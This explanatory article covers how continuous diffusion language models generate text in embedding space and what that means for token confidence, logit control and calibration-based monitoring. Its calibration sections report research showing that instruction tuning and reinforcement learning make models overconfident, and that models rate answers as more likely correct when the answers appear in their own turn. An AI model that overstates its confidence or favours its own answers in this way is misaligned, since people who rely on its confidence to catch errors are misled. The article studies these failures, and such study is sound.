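# Token confidence, logit control and transparency in language models that generate in continuous embedding space

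## How does a language model generate text in continuous embedding space?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Most produce it one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Before choosing each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in that vocabulary. People read these probabilities as a measure of confidence, edit them to forbid or favour particular words, and use them to check which other tokens were nearly as likely.

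Continuous diffusion language models start from random vectors, one per position in the text, refine all the vectors together over a number of steps, and convert them into tokens late in the process or only at the very end. Token probabilities may exist at every step, at a single step, or only inside a separate component. How much token confidence, logit control and transparency users lose compared with an ordinary language model depends on which of these designs the model uses.

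### One step of an autoregressive model

An autoregressive model draws each token from a distribution conditioned on the text so far. The probability of a whole text, p(x₁, …, x_N), is the product of the probabilities p(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1}) of its tokens.

Given the prompt "She poured the coffee into the", the model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of real numbers that represents it. The network's layers combine these vectors so that the one at the last position carries information about the whole prompt. A final matrix multiplication turns that vector into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "cup", "mug" and "sink", with logits 4, 3 and 2, softmax would give 67%, 24% and 9%. The model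 draws a token from this distribution or takes the most likely one (the argmax), appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that real vocabularies range from about 32,000 to 256,000 entries, so each step produces that many logits.

Dieleman (2026), an early contributor to the field, points out in the history *Continuous diffusion language models* that all these networks work on real-valued vectors internally. The model families differ in what they pass from one generation step to the next. An autoregressive model passes on a token, which anyone can read.

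### Denoising tokens and denoising vectors

Developers train a diffusion model by adding varying amounts of noise to real examples and having the model recover the originals. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

In a discrete diffusion model, the damage consists of missing or wrong tokens. Most such models replace tokens with a special mask symbol, but Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma replaces them with random tokens. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes its generation procedure, which starts from a canvas of up to 256 random vocabulary tokens. At each step the model reads the whole canvas, keeps the predictions with low entropy (those where most of the probability is on a few candidates) and fills the remaining positions with new random tokens. The canvas is always made of tokens,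 and the model has to compute a distribution at every position to decide which predictions to keep.

In a continuous diffusion language model the damage is Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve, and it falls on the embeddings. A clear example comes from a group at MIT: Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, short for Embedded Language Flows. For training, they turn each text into clean embeddings x with a frozen, pretrained encoder called T5. These embeddings are contextual, so the vector for "bank" depends on whether the neighbouring words concern rivers or money. They then draw noise ε of the same shape and mix the two:

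z_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The state z_t moves in a straight line from pure noise ε at t = 0 to the clean text x at t = 1, so its velocity is v = x − ε. Because x is unknown during generation, the network predicts it. Since x − z_t = (1 − t)(x − ε), the prediction x_pred gives the velocity as v = (x_pred − z_t)/(1 − t).

For example, suppose a single number has clean value 2 and noise −1. At t = 0.25, z = −0.25. If the network correctly predicts 2, the velocity is 2.25/0.75 = 3, and a step of length 0.25 moves z to 0.5, which matches the formula's value at t = 0.5. A perfect prediction would let the model finish in one large step, but early predictions are poor. When z is almost pure noise, the best prediction is an average over many possible texts, so the model needs repeated steps to make it more specific.

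### ELF's generation procedure, line by line

1. Draw z from a Gaussian distribution, one vector per position. In the default model each vector has 512 numbers, and the texts in the main experiment are 1,024 tokens long. Set the "previous prediction" to zeros.
2. Choose a schedule of times from 0 to 1. ELF's schedule takes small steps near the noise and larger ones towards the end.
3. Join z to the previous prediction and run the network in "denoise" mode. Its output, x_pred, is a new guess at the clean embedding for every position.
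4. Compute v = (x_pred − z)/(1 − t), multiply it by the length of the time interval and add the result to z. Go back to line 3 until t reaches 1.
5. Run the same network once more on z, now in "decode" mode, with zeros in place of the previous prediction.
6. Multiply the output by a learned "unembedding" matrix. This yields the logits, one row per position and one column per vocabulary token.
7. Take the argmax of each row. Those tokens are the text.

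The vocabulary plays no part until line 6. Before that there are no logits to look at or change, however many steps the loop takes. The procedure doesn't apply a softmax even at the end, since the largest logit is also the largest probability, though anyone who wants probabilities can compute them from the logits. In this version there is no drawing of tokens either: all the chance lies in the starting noise. (Hu and colleagues also offer a sampler that injects a little fresh noise at each step, and it does better when steps are few.)

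The last interval ends at t = 1, so its length is 1 − t, which cancels the denominator in line 4 and makes the final state equal to the network's last x_pred. The decoding pass receives this prediction as input, so the logits describe how the network decodes its own prediction.

Decoding clean embeddings would be too easy a training task, so ELF first adds noise to them, at a different level for each position. The network learns to correct a noisy vector using its neighbours, which makes decoding more tolerant of imperfect vectors from the denoising loop. Denoising makes up 80% of training and decoding 20%, and both use the same weights. For prompted tasks such as translation, ELF places the prompt's clean embeddings before the noisy positions and keeps them unchanged throughout.

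### Self-conditioning

Passing the "previous prediction" to the network in line 3 is called self-conditioning, and almost every continuous language model does it. It lets the network revise its last prediction instead of making each new one from the current noisy vectors alone. During training, Hu and colleagues run the network twice on about half the denoising examples, first to obtain a prediction and then to improve it. Generation needs no extra pass because the previous step has already produced a prediction. With self-conditioning, the full state includes both z and the last prediction.

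For years it was unclear why feeding the network's predictions back in helps so much. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Davis, Roos and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, traces part of the gain to a mismatch between training and generation. Near the end of the path, the network is trained almost entirely on clean tokens. During generation it follows its own predictions, which always give some weight to more than one token, so it reaches mixtures that it rarely encountered in training. Feeding predictions back in during training exposes it to such mixtures.

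They tested this with small models that write Python programs for grade-school maths problems. The models represented each token as a one-hot vector, a long row of zeros with a single 1. Self-conditioning raised the best accuracy from 4.42% to 8.34%. Training on artificial mixtures, with no second pass, raised it to 16.00%, which is good evidence that the mismatch is real. They also found that the noise is so large relative to a one-hot vector that the network struggles to identify the underlying token. The previous prediction helps with this too. It is less certain how far either finding applies to ELF's contextual embeddings.

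### Squared error on vectors, cross-entropy on tokens

ELF trains its denoising loop with squared error, the squared distance between the predicted and true vectors. It computes this loss on velocities, which multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 − t)². Other developers use cross-entropy, the usual loss for autoregressive models. In that case, the network outputs logits at every noise level, softmax turns them into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true token's probability.

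A model that minimises squared error and one that minimises cross-entropy would predict the same embedding. Suppose that, given a noisy state, the true token is "cup" with probability 0.7 and "mug" with probability 0.3, and that each token has one fixed embedding. The output that minimises squared error is the weighted average, 0.7 times the vector for "cup" plus 0.3 times the vector for "mug". The output that minimises cross-entropy is the two probabilities, and weighting the embeddings by them gives the same average. Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, the DeepMind paper that introduced the model CDCD, called this method score interpolation and noted that it has the same optimum as the ordinary diffusion loss. In theory, then, predicting through a softmax loses no accuracy, and it gives a distribution over tokens at every step.

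The probabilities cannot be recovered from the average alone, because different sets of probabilities can produce the same average. For example, if "cup" were at 0 on a line, "glass" at 0.5 and "mug" at 1, the average would be 0.5 both for certainty about "glass" and for an even split between "cup" and "mug". This overlap is unavoidable when a model has tens of thousands of tokens in a space of far fewer dimensions.

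Both losses also cause problems when developers train the embeddings jointly with the denoiser. Making all embeddings identical minimizes squared error but makes the task trivial. Cross-entropy pushes embeddings apart without limit, because distant vectors are easier to distinguish under noise. Dieleman and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every embedding at one. Davis and colleagues find that cross-entropy still spreads embeddings until their decoding errors are much like those of one-hot vectors. ELF avoids both problems by freezing its encoder. But this kind of per-step cross-entropy needs a finite list of embeddings to average over, and contextual embeddings have no such list.

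A model trained mainly with squared error can still compute token probabilities. Sigma, a model family from NVIDIA presented in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), computes a softmax over its 131,072 tokens at every step and uses it to form an average embedding of 16 numbers. About nine in ten training blocks use the squared error between this average and the true embedding, and the rest use cross-entropy at the clean end of the path. The diffusion loss at the noisy steps depends on the probabilities only through the average embedding, so it doesn't directly train each probability to be correct. ConvergeFlow, described in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026), also forms a weighted average of token embeddings and trains it with squared error.

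### Five designs, by where token probabilities exist

Some models use a loop like ELF's but add a softmax at every step. At each step, *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) runs the network on the noisy vectors to get a token distribution for every position. It then averages the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and moves the vectors towards the result. After the last step, one more pass and an argmax produce the text. The training loss is minimised when the predicted distribution at each position equals P(token | noisy state) for that position. Sigma does much the same in blocks of 32 tokens. It denoises a block, reads out its tokens by argmax, adds them to the prefix and begins the next block from new noise.

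CALM, which Shao and colleagues built at Tencent, is autoregressive, but it predicts vectors that each stand for several tokens. A separately trained autoencoder compresses a chunk of K tokens into one vector. With K = 4 and vectors of 128 numbers, its decoder recovers over 99.9% of the tokens. The language model processes the text so far, and a small generative head turns its output plus some random numbers into the next vector in a single pass. The decoder then converts that vector into four tokens by computing logits and taking the argmax, and those tokens serve as input for the next chunk. Feeding the vectors back directly lowered performance. The model can sample the next vector but cannot compute its probability, so sampling at a lower temperature, which ordinarily means rescaling logits, required a new algorithm.

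| Design | Examples | What passes between steps | Where token probabilities exist | When tokens become final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Most large language models | Tokens | Before every token, given the text so far | One at a time |
| Discrete diffusion | DiffusionGemma | Tokens, some of them masked or random | At every position and every step, given the current canvas | Gradually, as the canvas settles |
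| Continuous, softmax at every step | CDCD, LangFlow, Sigma | Noisy vectors | At every position and every step, given the noisy vectors | After the last step (in Sigma, of each block) |
| Continuous, softmax at the last step only | ELF | Noisy vectors | At every position, once, given the finished vectors | After the last step |
| Compressed vectors for several tokens | CALM | Decoded tokens, K at a time | Only in the decoder, given a vector already drawn | One chunk at a time |

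The four continuous diffusion models in the table (CDCD, LangFlow, Sigma and ELF) also use self-conditioning, so each step receives the previous step's prediction along with the noisy vectors. Some models have features of more than one row. Diffusion-LM, the first of the continuous diffusion models, trains its denoiser to output vectors and uses a softmax only to round those vectors to words. But its optional "clamping" trick replaces each intermediate prediction with the nearest word embedding, because the predicted vectors otherwise did not match single words.

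### From Diffusion-LM to Sigma

The earliest diffusion models for text, in 2021, were discrete. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) then applied Gaussian noise to word embeddings, and at least six variants, including CDCD, followed by the end of that year. After 2023, almost all new work returned to discrete tokens, a change Dieleman calls the "continuous extinction". He offers two explanations that he labels speculative. The first is that ChatGPT shifted researchers' attention from theoretical elegance to performance, and discrete methods looked closer to what already worked. The second is a May 2023 finding by Gulrajani and Hashimoto that their continuous model, Plaid, needed 64 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to achieve the same result.

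Hybrids of the two approaches appeared in the second half of 2025, and in 2026 researchers returned to purely continuous models, releasing many, including LangFlow and ELF. Most were small; ELF's largest version has 652 million parameters. In October 2026 NVIDIA released Sigma in versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, initialised from an existing autoregressive model and trained on over 300 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues report that Sigma outperforms matched autoregressive and masked-diffusion models on standard maths and coding tests, most consistently on coding. Their project page, *Nemotron-Labs-Sigma*, describes its average after fine-tuning as on par with NVIDIA's own masked-diffusion model. Together, these results probably show parity with an edge in coding, far from a 64-fold gap.

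### Why developers want continuous states

The main attraction of continuous models is speed. A discrete diffusion model that fills several positions in one step draws each token independently. If the next two words should be either "San Diego" or "Los Angeles", with equal odds, independent draws will produce "San Angeles" or "Los Diego" half the time. Discrete models reduce such errors by choosing only a few tokens per step, which requires many steps. A continuous model can follow a deterministic path from its starting noise to the text, so the noise determines both words together. Developers can then train a second network to do in one step what the original does in many, a process called distillation. In principle, even a one-step model keeps the words consistent, although Dieleman adds that limited network capacity makes this hard in practice.

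Hu and colleagues measured the effect by generative perplexity, which is low when another language model (here GPT-2 Large) assigns the generated text high probability. With eight steps, distilled ELF scored 23, against 113 and 118 for distilled versions of two discrete models, MDLM and Duo. With one step it scored 136, against 1,261 and 5,743. These gaps overstate the difference in quality, because repetitive text also has low perplexity and ELF's eight-step samples were somewhat less diverse. When Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 grade undistilled samples from 1 to 5, ELF's overall mark was 1.97, with Duo at 1.96 and MDLM at 1.94. ELF was more fluent than Duo but much worse on repetition (2.40 against 3.89). ELF needed only 32 steps for this, against 1,024 for the others, which still supports the claim that it is faster. At larger scale, Yang and colleagues distilled Sigma to produce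 eight tokens per pass of the network on maths and four on coding, with negligible loss of accuracy.

Developers can also control the output with classifier-free guidance, which has contributed much to the success of image generators. It compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. For ELF the formula is v = ω·v(with prompt) + (1 − ω)·v(without prompt), where ω above 1 strengthens the prompt's influence. This arithmetic works unchanged because velocities are vectors, whereas researchers have found guidance less effective in discrete models. Sigma depends on guidance for good results in maths and coding.

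Diffusion-LM used another form of steering. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a desired property, such as a particular parse tree, and adjusted the vectors slightly along the classifier's gradient at each step. Across six control tasks, this nearly doubled the success rate of earlier methods that leave the language model unchanged. The method works because vectors, unlike tokens, can be changed by small amounts in any direction.

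Another argument for continuous space is that the model can delay choosing a word. Dieleman and colleagues observed in 2022 that a vector can stand for a mixture of candidate words while the model works out the rest of the text. A masked model must either choose a word or leave a blank, and an early wrong choice is hard to repair. Models that can re-randomise positions, such as DiffusionGemma, have weakened this argument. Delaying the choice also makes it harder to tell how sure the model is. Halfway through ELF's loop, a vector may well hold the uncertainty between "cup" and "mug", but the procedure doesn't output that uncertainty as a number.

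## What are token probabilities good for, and how far can they be trusted?

When an autoregressive model answers "Paris", it has already computed the probability of that token. The usefulness of that probability depends on how often answers given, say, a 90% probability are right. The reliability of such probabilities is the baseline for judging continuous models, because lacking them is a small loss if they would have misled people anyway.

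### Calibration and ranking, with ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N answers into bins B_m by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

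ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Suppose a model answers five questions at 90% confidence and gets four right, then answers five more at 60% confidence and gets two right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each confidence bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, or 15%.

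A developer could bring the ECE to zero by relabelling 90% as 80% and 60% as 40%. Labelling all ten answers 60%, the overall accuracy, also gives an ECE of zero, but the confidence then no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones. So researchers also measure how well confidence ranks answers, usually with AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has an AUROC of 0.71. The first relabelling leaves it at 0.71 because the order of the answers stays the same, and the second lowers it to 0.5.

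The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The original labels score 0.225, the first relabelling 0.20 and the second 0.24.

### Four uses in monitoring

Most uses of confidence apply a threshold. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast model for making decisions, gives the standard rule of accepting an answer if its probability is at least τ and deferring it otherwise. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the example above, a threshold of 80% gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, compared with 40% risk if every answer is accepted.

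**Flagging doubtful answers** is easiest when the answer is a single token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability a model gives the letter "B" is its confidence in that whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured such probabilities for six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They scored the probabilities of all four options. The base versions of the models, which had only been pretrained, had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 4% and 10%. A monitor that flags low-probability letters from these base models can therefore use each probability as a rough estimate of the chance that the answer is correct.

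**Detecting fabricated facts** usually involves answers of several tokens, so the score is the probability of the whole answer given the question. *GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025) tested this score with three autoregressive models on trivia (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ), where a wrong answer is a false factual claim. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 on trivia and 0.61 to 0.74 on science, with ECEs from 13% to 25%. The score is good enough for a first filter, but it will miss many false claims. Asking the models to state their confidence in words gave a worse ranking in all six comparisons.

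Some detectors instead use entropy over the vocabulary, −Σ p log p, which depends on the probability of every candidate token. For example, a token with a probability of 50% may have one alternative or thousands of unlikely ones. Token confidence is the same in both cases, but entropy is much higher in the second.

**Sending uncertain cases to a person** works only if the answers the model scores highest are mostly correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and ranked its answers by average log-likelihood per token. Among the most confident 80% of answers, 36.9% were wrong. To get errors down to 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions itself, leaving the rest to a person. When the model checked its answers in a second pass, it could answer 46.3% at the same error rate.

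The way token probabilities are combined also matters. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same study found 44.4% errors at 80% coverage with averaged log-likelihoods and 37.5% with summed ones. Summing also did better here than the second pass, which gave 39.5%. Whichever score developers use, they need to test the threshold on labelled cases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate on accepted answers below a set limit, with a statistical guarantee. The procedure uses percentages that the model writes out, but the deferral rule would work the same way with token probabilities.

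**Abstaining** differs from deferral in who decides. *GLiDE* points out that the caller imposes deferral after the model has answered, whereas the model itself chooses to abstain by saying "I don't know", a behaviour it learns in training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured Gemma 27B's confidence in its chosen answers, then let it decline to answer, over 1,000 trials. Confidence predicted abstention, but the tipping point between abstaining and answering was only 38.6% confidence. When told what threshold to apply, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, and a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. A developer who wants a strict cutoff should therefore probably apply it outside the model, which requires access to the confidence value.

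### Doubt about facts and doubt about wording

A token's probability falls whenever several continuations are plausible, whether they differ in fact or only in phrasing. For the capital of France, one model might assign 40% probability to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris" and 30% to "The capital is Paris", while another might assign 40% to "Paris", 30% to "Lyon" and 30% to "Marseille". The top answer's probability and the entropy over answers (1.09 with natural logarithms) are the same for both models, but only the second model's distribution reflects uncertainty about the fact.

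Semantic entropy separates the two. To compute it, one draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and takes the entropy over the groups. The first model then scores 0 and the second still scores 1.09. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). The method requires repeated sampling, which is also a way to estimate confidence when a model provides no usable probabilities.

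*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that the grouped frequencies indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. It found that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of whole answers, even though they are trained only to predict the next token. If 70% of a base model's sampled answers share one meaning, that meaning is right about 70% of the time. However, semantic entropy can't catch a consistent error, since a model that gives the same wrong date ten times has an entropy of zero.

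### What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning do to calibration

The good results for base models don't carry over to the instruction-tuned models that people use. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the same MMLU questions through the instruction-tuned version of each model, first as plain text and then in its chat format. Average ECE rose from 6% in the base models to 19% after instruction tuning and 22% with the chat format added. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 6% to 11%, but Gemma 3 4B rose from 6% to 42%. Accuracy improved by under five points on average, while the models' probabilities became a much worse guide to which answers to doubt.

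The researchers traced part of the chat format's effect to what they call ownership bias. They showed each model a candidate answer, either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was on average 16 points higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that tuned models were overconfident whichever tuning dataset developers had used. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the reference token a probability slightly below 100%, reduced calibration error on MMLU with almost no change in accuracy,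 so at least some of the harm from tuning is avoidable.

Incentives probably help explain why the problem persists. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A blind guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 points on average, so a developer who optimises for the benchmark will end up with a model that guesses.

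Reinforcement learning adds to the overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model solved more problems.

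Their explanation is that expected reward equals the total probability of all correct responses, so a model gains by moving probability from wrong responses to correct ones, and nothing rewards it for remaining unsure. They claim that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response, which is too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. They also prove that if a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively correlated with correctness, the training direction that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Their remedy is to have the model write out a separate confidence figure and to train that figure with its own reward.

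### Discrete diffusion models have a softmax and are still miscalibrated

A masked diffusion model computes token probabilities from the prompt and the partly filled text. The decoder also uses these probabilities to choose which positions to fill in first, so a wrong token with too high a probability is filled in early and becomes context for every later prediction.

*Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) measured how often such mistakes persist in a sampler that lets the model revise its tokens. Where the model's most confident choice was wrong, it kept the wrong token 70.1% of the time and recovered the right one 9.2% of the time. After retraining that lowered the model's confidence in its own errors, it kept the wrong token 17.0% of the time and recovered the right one 50.2% of the time. *The Confidence Shortcut* describes a related failure in multi-digit addition. The decoder commits to digits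 that look easy locally before it has resolved the distant digits they depend on, and makes high-confidence errors.

The widest set of calibration figures comes from Jiang and Park's *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026). They tested two masked diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, on six tasks. They recorded each token's probability when the decoder fixed it and took the geometric mean over the generated text as the model's confidence. They then compared this confidence with whether the model had completed the task.

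The table gives the paper's results, in percentages, for ordinary confidence-based decoding and for its own method, BAYESER. MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests, GSM8K and MATH500 are maths tests, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number.

| Task | Dream accuracy | Dream ECE | Dream ECE, BAYESER | LLaDA accuracy | LLaDA ECE | LLaDA ECE, BAYESER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
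| Sudoku (4×4) | 97.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 76.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| MBPP | 57.6 | 29.2 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 30.9 | 20.2 | 18.3 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| MATH500 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.0 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| Countdown | 18.9 | 66.5 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 |

Dream's average confidence may barely differ across most of the tasks, even though it looks well calibrated on Sudoku and very poorly calibrated on Countdown. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Dream this sum lies between 85% and 88% on every task except Sudoku, while accuracy ranges from 19% to 76%. If Dream is overconfident in every bin, its low ECE on GSM8K mostly reflects its high accuracy on that task.

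BAYESER is meant to fix this by treating some of the model's weights as uncertain. At each step, it averages the token probabilities from ten slightly different versions of the model and first fills in the positions where the averaged distribution has the lowest entropy. For Dream, this roughly halves the error on MBPP and cuts it by more than half on Countdown, where accuracy also rises to 27.8%. The uncertainty estimates fitted on MBPP also help on HumanEval without refitting. But the Dream figures are for the best-calibrated settings Jiang and Park report, which probably makes the method look better than it is, and with LLaDA the gains are small or absent. The method also increases evaluation time on HumanEval from 13.4 minutes to at least 17.4.

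ECE for the same model can vary widely between studies. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) measured 42.8% for LLaDA on GSM8K, compared with Jiang and Park's 17.5%. LLaDA's accuracy was also 20 points lower in their study, and they suggest that a smaller generation budget is one reason their results differ from earlier ones. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) used LLaDA to classify texts and found raw ECE typically between 40% and 70%.

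Yadav and colleagues tested how typing errors affect LLaDA by swapping characters in 400 GSM8K prompts. Accuracy fell from 56.0% on the clean prompts to 37.3% on the altered ones, but average confidence only fell from 98.8% to 98.2%. AUROC dropped from 0.666 to 0.575, so confidence was also close to useless for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction that flattens all the probabilities by the same factor, reduced ECE from 61.0% to 13.3% and left AUROC at 0.575. The first relabelling in the ten-answer example did the same on a smaller scale. When used as a confidence score, a detector that looks for signs of typos in the model's internal vectors had an ECE of 1.2% and an AUROC of 0.533, which is close to what labelling every answer with the overall accuracy would give. Token entropy and nine other signals that take little compute all had AUROCs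 below 0.590. Semantic entropy over ten extra samples reached 0.791.

Two autoregressive models did somewhat better on the same noisy prompts, with AUROCs of 0.628 (LLaMA 3 8B) and 0.612 (Qwen 2.5 7B), against 0.575 for LLaDA and 0.540 for Dream. This is weak evidence about the two families, since it covers only four models and their confidence scores aren't defined in quite the same way. LLaMA was also badly calibrated, with an ECE of 57.6%, and on clean prompts Qwen's confidence scores ranked its answers less well than LLaDA's did.

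Building on earlier work by Li, Liu and Zhang, Yadav and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model given a garbled question reconstructs a coherent problem and solves that one. In their account, the model's probabilities reflect how well the answer fits the reconstructed problem, so they stay high even when the user asked something else.

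## What do the probabilities in a continuous model measure?

An autoregressive model computes token probabilities and then samples from them. In a continuous model, most of the randomness enters at the start as noise, and the model applies its softmax to vectors already shaped by that noise. The softmax therefore computes a token's probability given one particular, partly denoised state. This probability can be 99.9% even if the token had only a 40% chance given the prompt.

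Predictive confidence and readout certainty are different quantities. Predictive confidence is the probability of a token given the prompt and any existing text, before any random choice has determined the token. Readout certainty is the probability of a token given the state that the model is converting into text.

### Two tokens on a line

Suppose a prompt has a one-token answer, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the embeddings are single numbers, +1 for A and −1 for B. Noise enters as in ELF, so z_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε. If the token is A, the possible values of z_t form a bell curve centred on t with standard deviation 1 − t. If it is B, the curve is centred on −t. Bayes' rule adds the log of the prior odds to the log of the ratio between the two curves' heights at z:

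log-odds of A = log(0.6/0.4) + [(z + t)² − (z − t)²] / [2(1 − t)²] = log(0.6/0.4) + 2tz/(1 − t)²

The first term comes from the prompt and the second from the state. The factor that multiplies z is 0 at t = 0, 4 at t = 0.5 and 180 at t = 0.9, so the state soon outweighs the prompt.

A perfectly trained softmax would output these odds. The table gives A's probability along the centres of the two curves, z = t and z = −t, and along one actual generation path, which starts from a noise value of −0.5.

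| t | A's probability at z = t | A's probability at z = −t | A's probability on the path from −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.99999 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

The path in the last column assumes a perfect network, very small steps and no noise after the start. Under those conditions paths on a line cannot cross, so the lowest 40% of starting values, those below about −0.25, must end at B and the rest at A. A run that starts at −0.5 therefore ends at B, even though its first softmax gives A 60%. By t = 0.7 the softmax gives B 99.9%. The prompt is the same throughout, and the model still produces B in 40% of runs.

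The last softmax of a continuous model is close to reading off a token that an autoregressive model has already drawn. If that model drew B and appended it to the text, the token in that position is B with certainty, but this doesn't show how likely B was before the draw.

The softmax is still calibrated. Among all the noisy states where it gives A a probability of 92%, A is the underlying token in 92%. Averaged over every possible start, A's probability stays at 0.6 for every t, because posterior probabilities average to the prior. But a single run has only one start, so seeing the 60/40 split requires many runs or some other method.

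In terms of entropy, the relation is H(token) = I(token; state) + H(token | state). *CoDAR* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this identity to the conversion of vectors into tokens. H(token) is the uncertainty before the run, which is 0.67 nats in the example (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). I(token; state) is the part of that uncertainty that the state has already resolved. A softmax over the state shows only the remaining uncertainty, H(token | state), which denoising drives towards zero regardless of the total.

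Some samplers add fresh noise at each step, so randomness enters throughout the run. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, ran ELF this way several times from the same starting point. The decoder mapped the final states to tokens with high confidence, but the tokens differed between runs.

### The same formula with a full vocabulary

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Stochastic Localization for Non-autoregressive Generation*, derive the general version for embeddings of length one. They scale the noisy vector so that the noise level drops out of the formula, which leaves

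p(v | z) ∝ π_v · exp(⟨z, x_v⟩)

Here π_v is the prior probability of token v, and x_v is its embedding. The product ⟨z, x_v⟩ equals the length of z times the cosine of the angle between z and x_v. The direction of z determines which tokens are likely, and its length determines how concentrated the distribution is. In a real text, the prompt and the other positions take the place of the fixed prior.

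The length of z grows as the noise falls, and the noise falls on a schedule that the developer picks. In Wu and colleagues' model, each position can follow its own schedule. One of their illustrations shows five positions at the same moment, with signal-to-noise ratios from 0 (fully masked) to 24.3 (settled). A developer could make any of them settle sooner by changing its schedule. Wu and colleagues note that the link between length and concentration is "not a calibration objective".

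LangFlow, which computes a softmax at every step, contains both terms of the formula in its code. Its logits are

logits = R(z, s) + c · z · Eᵀ

where R is the output of the network's main layers, s is the previous prediction, E is the table of token embeddings, and c is a factor that grows as the noise falls. The second term compares the noisy vector directly with every embedding, as 2tz/(1 − t)² does in the two-token case. Du and Ma split the two terms apart along 512 generation runs of 64 steps and checked how often each one alone would select the same token as their sum. At the first step the network's term agreed at 94.06% of positions and the embedding comparison at 0.01%. Halfway through, the figures were 44.78% and 3.43%. At the last step they were 55.86% and 89.69%.

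By the end, LangFlow mostly chooses the token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. The effects of distance and R aren't fully separate, though, because the network also receives the noisy vector, which makes R more than a prior.

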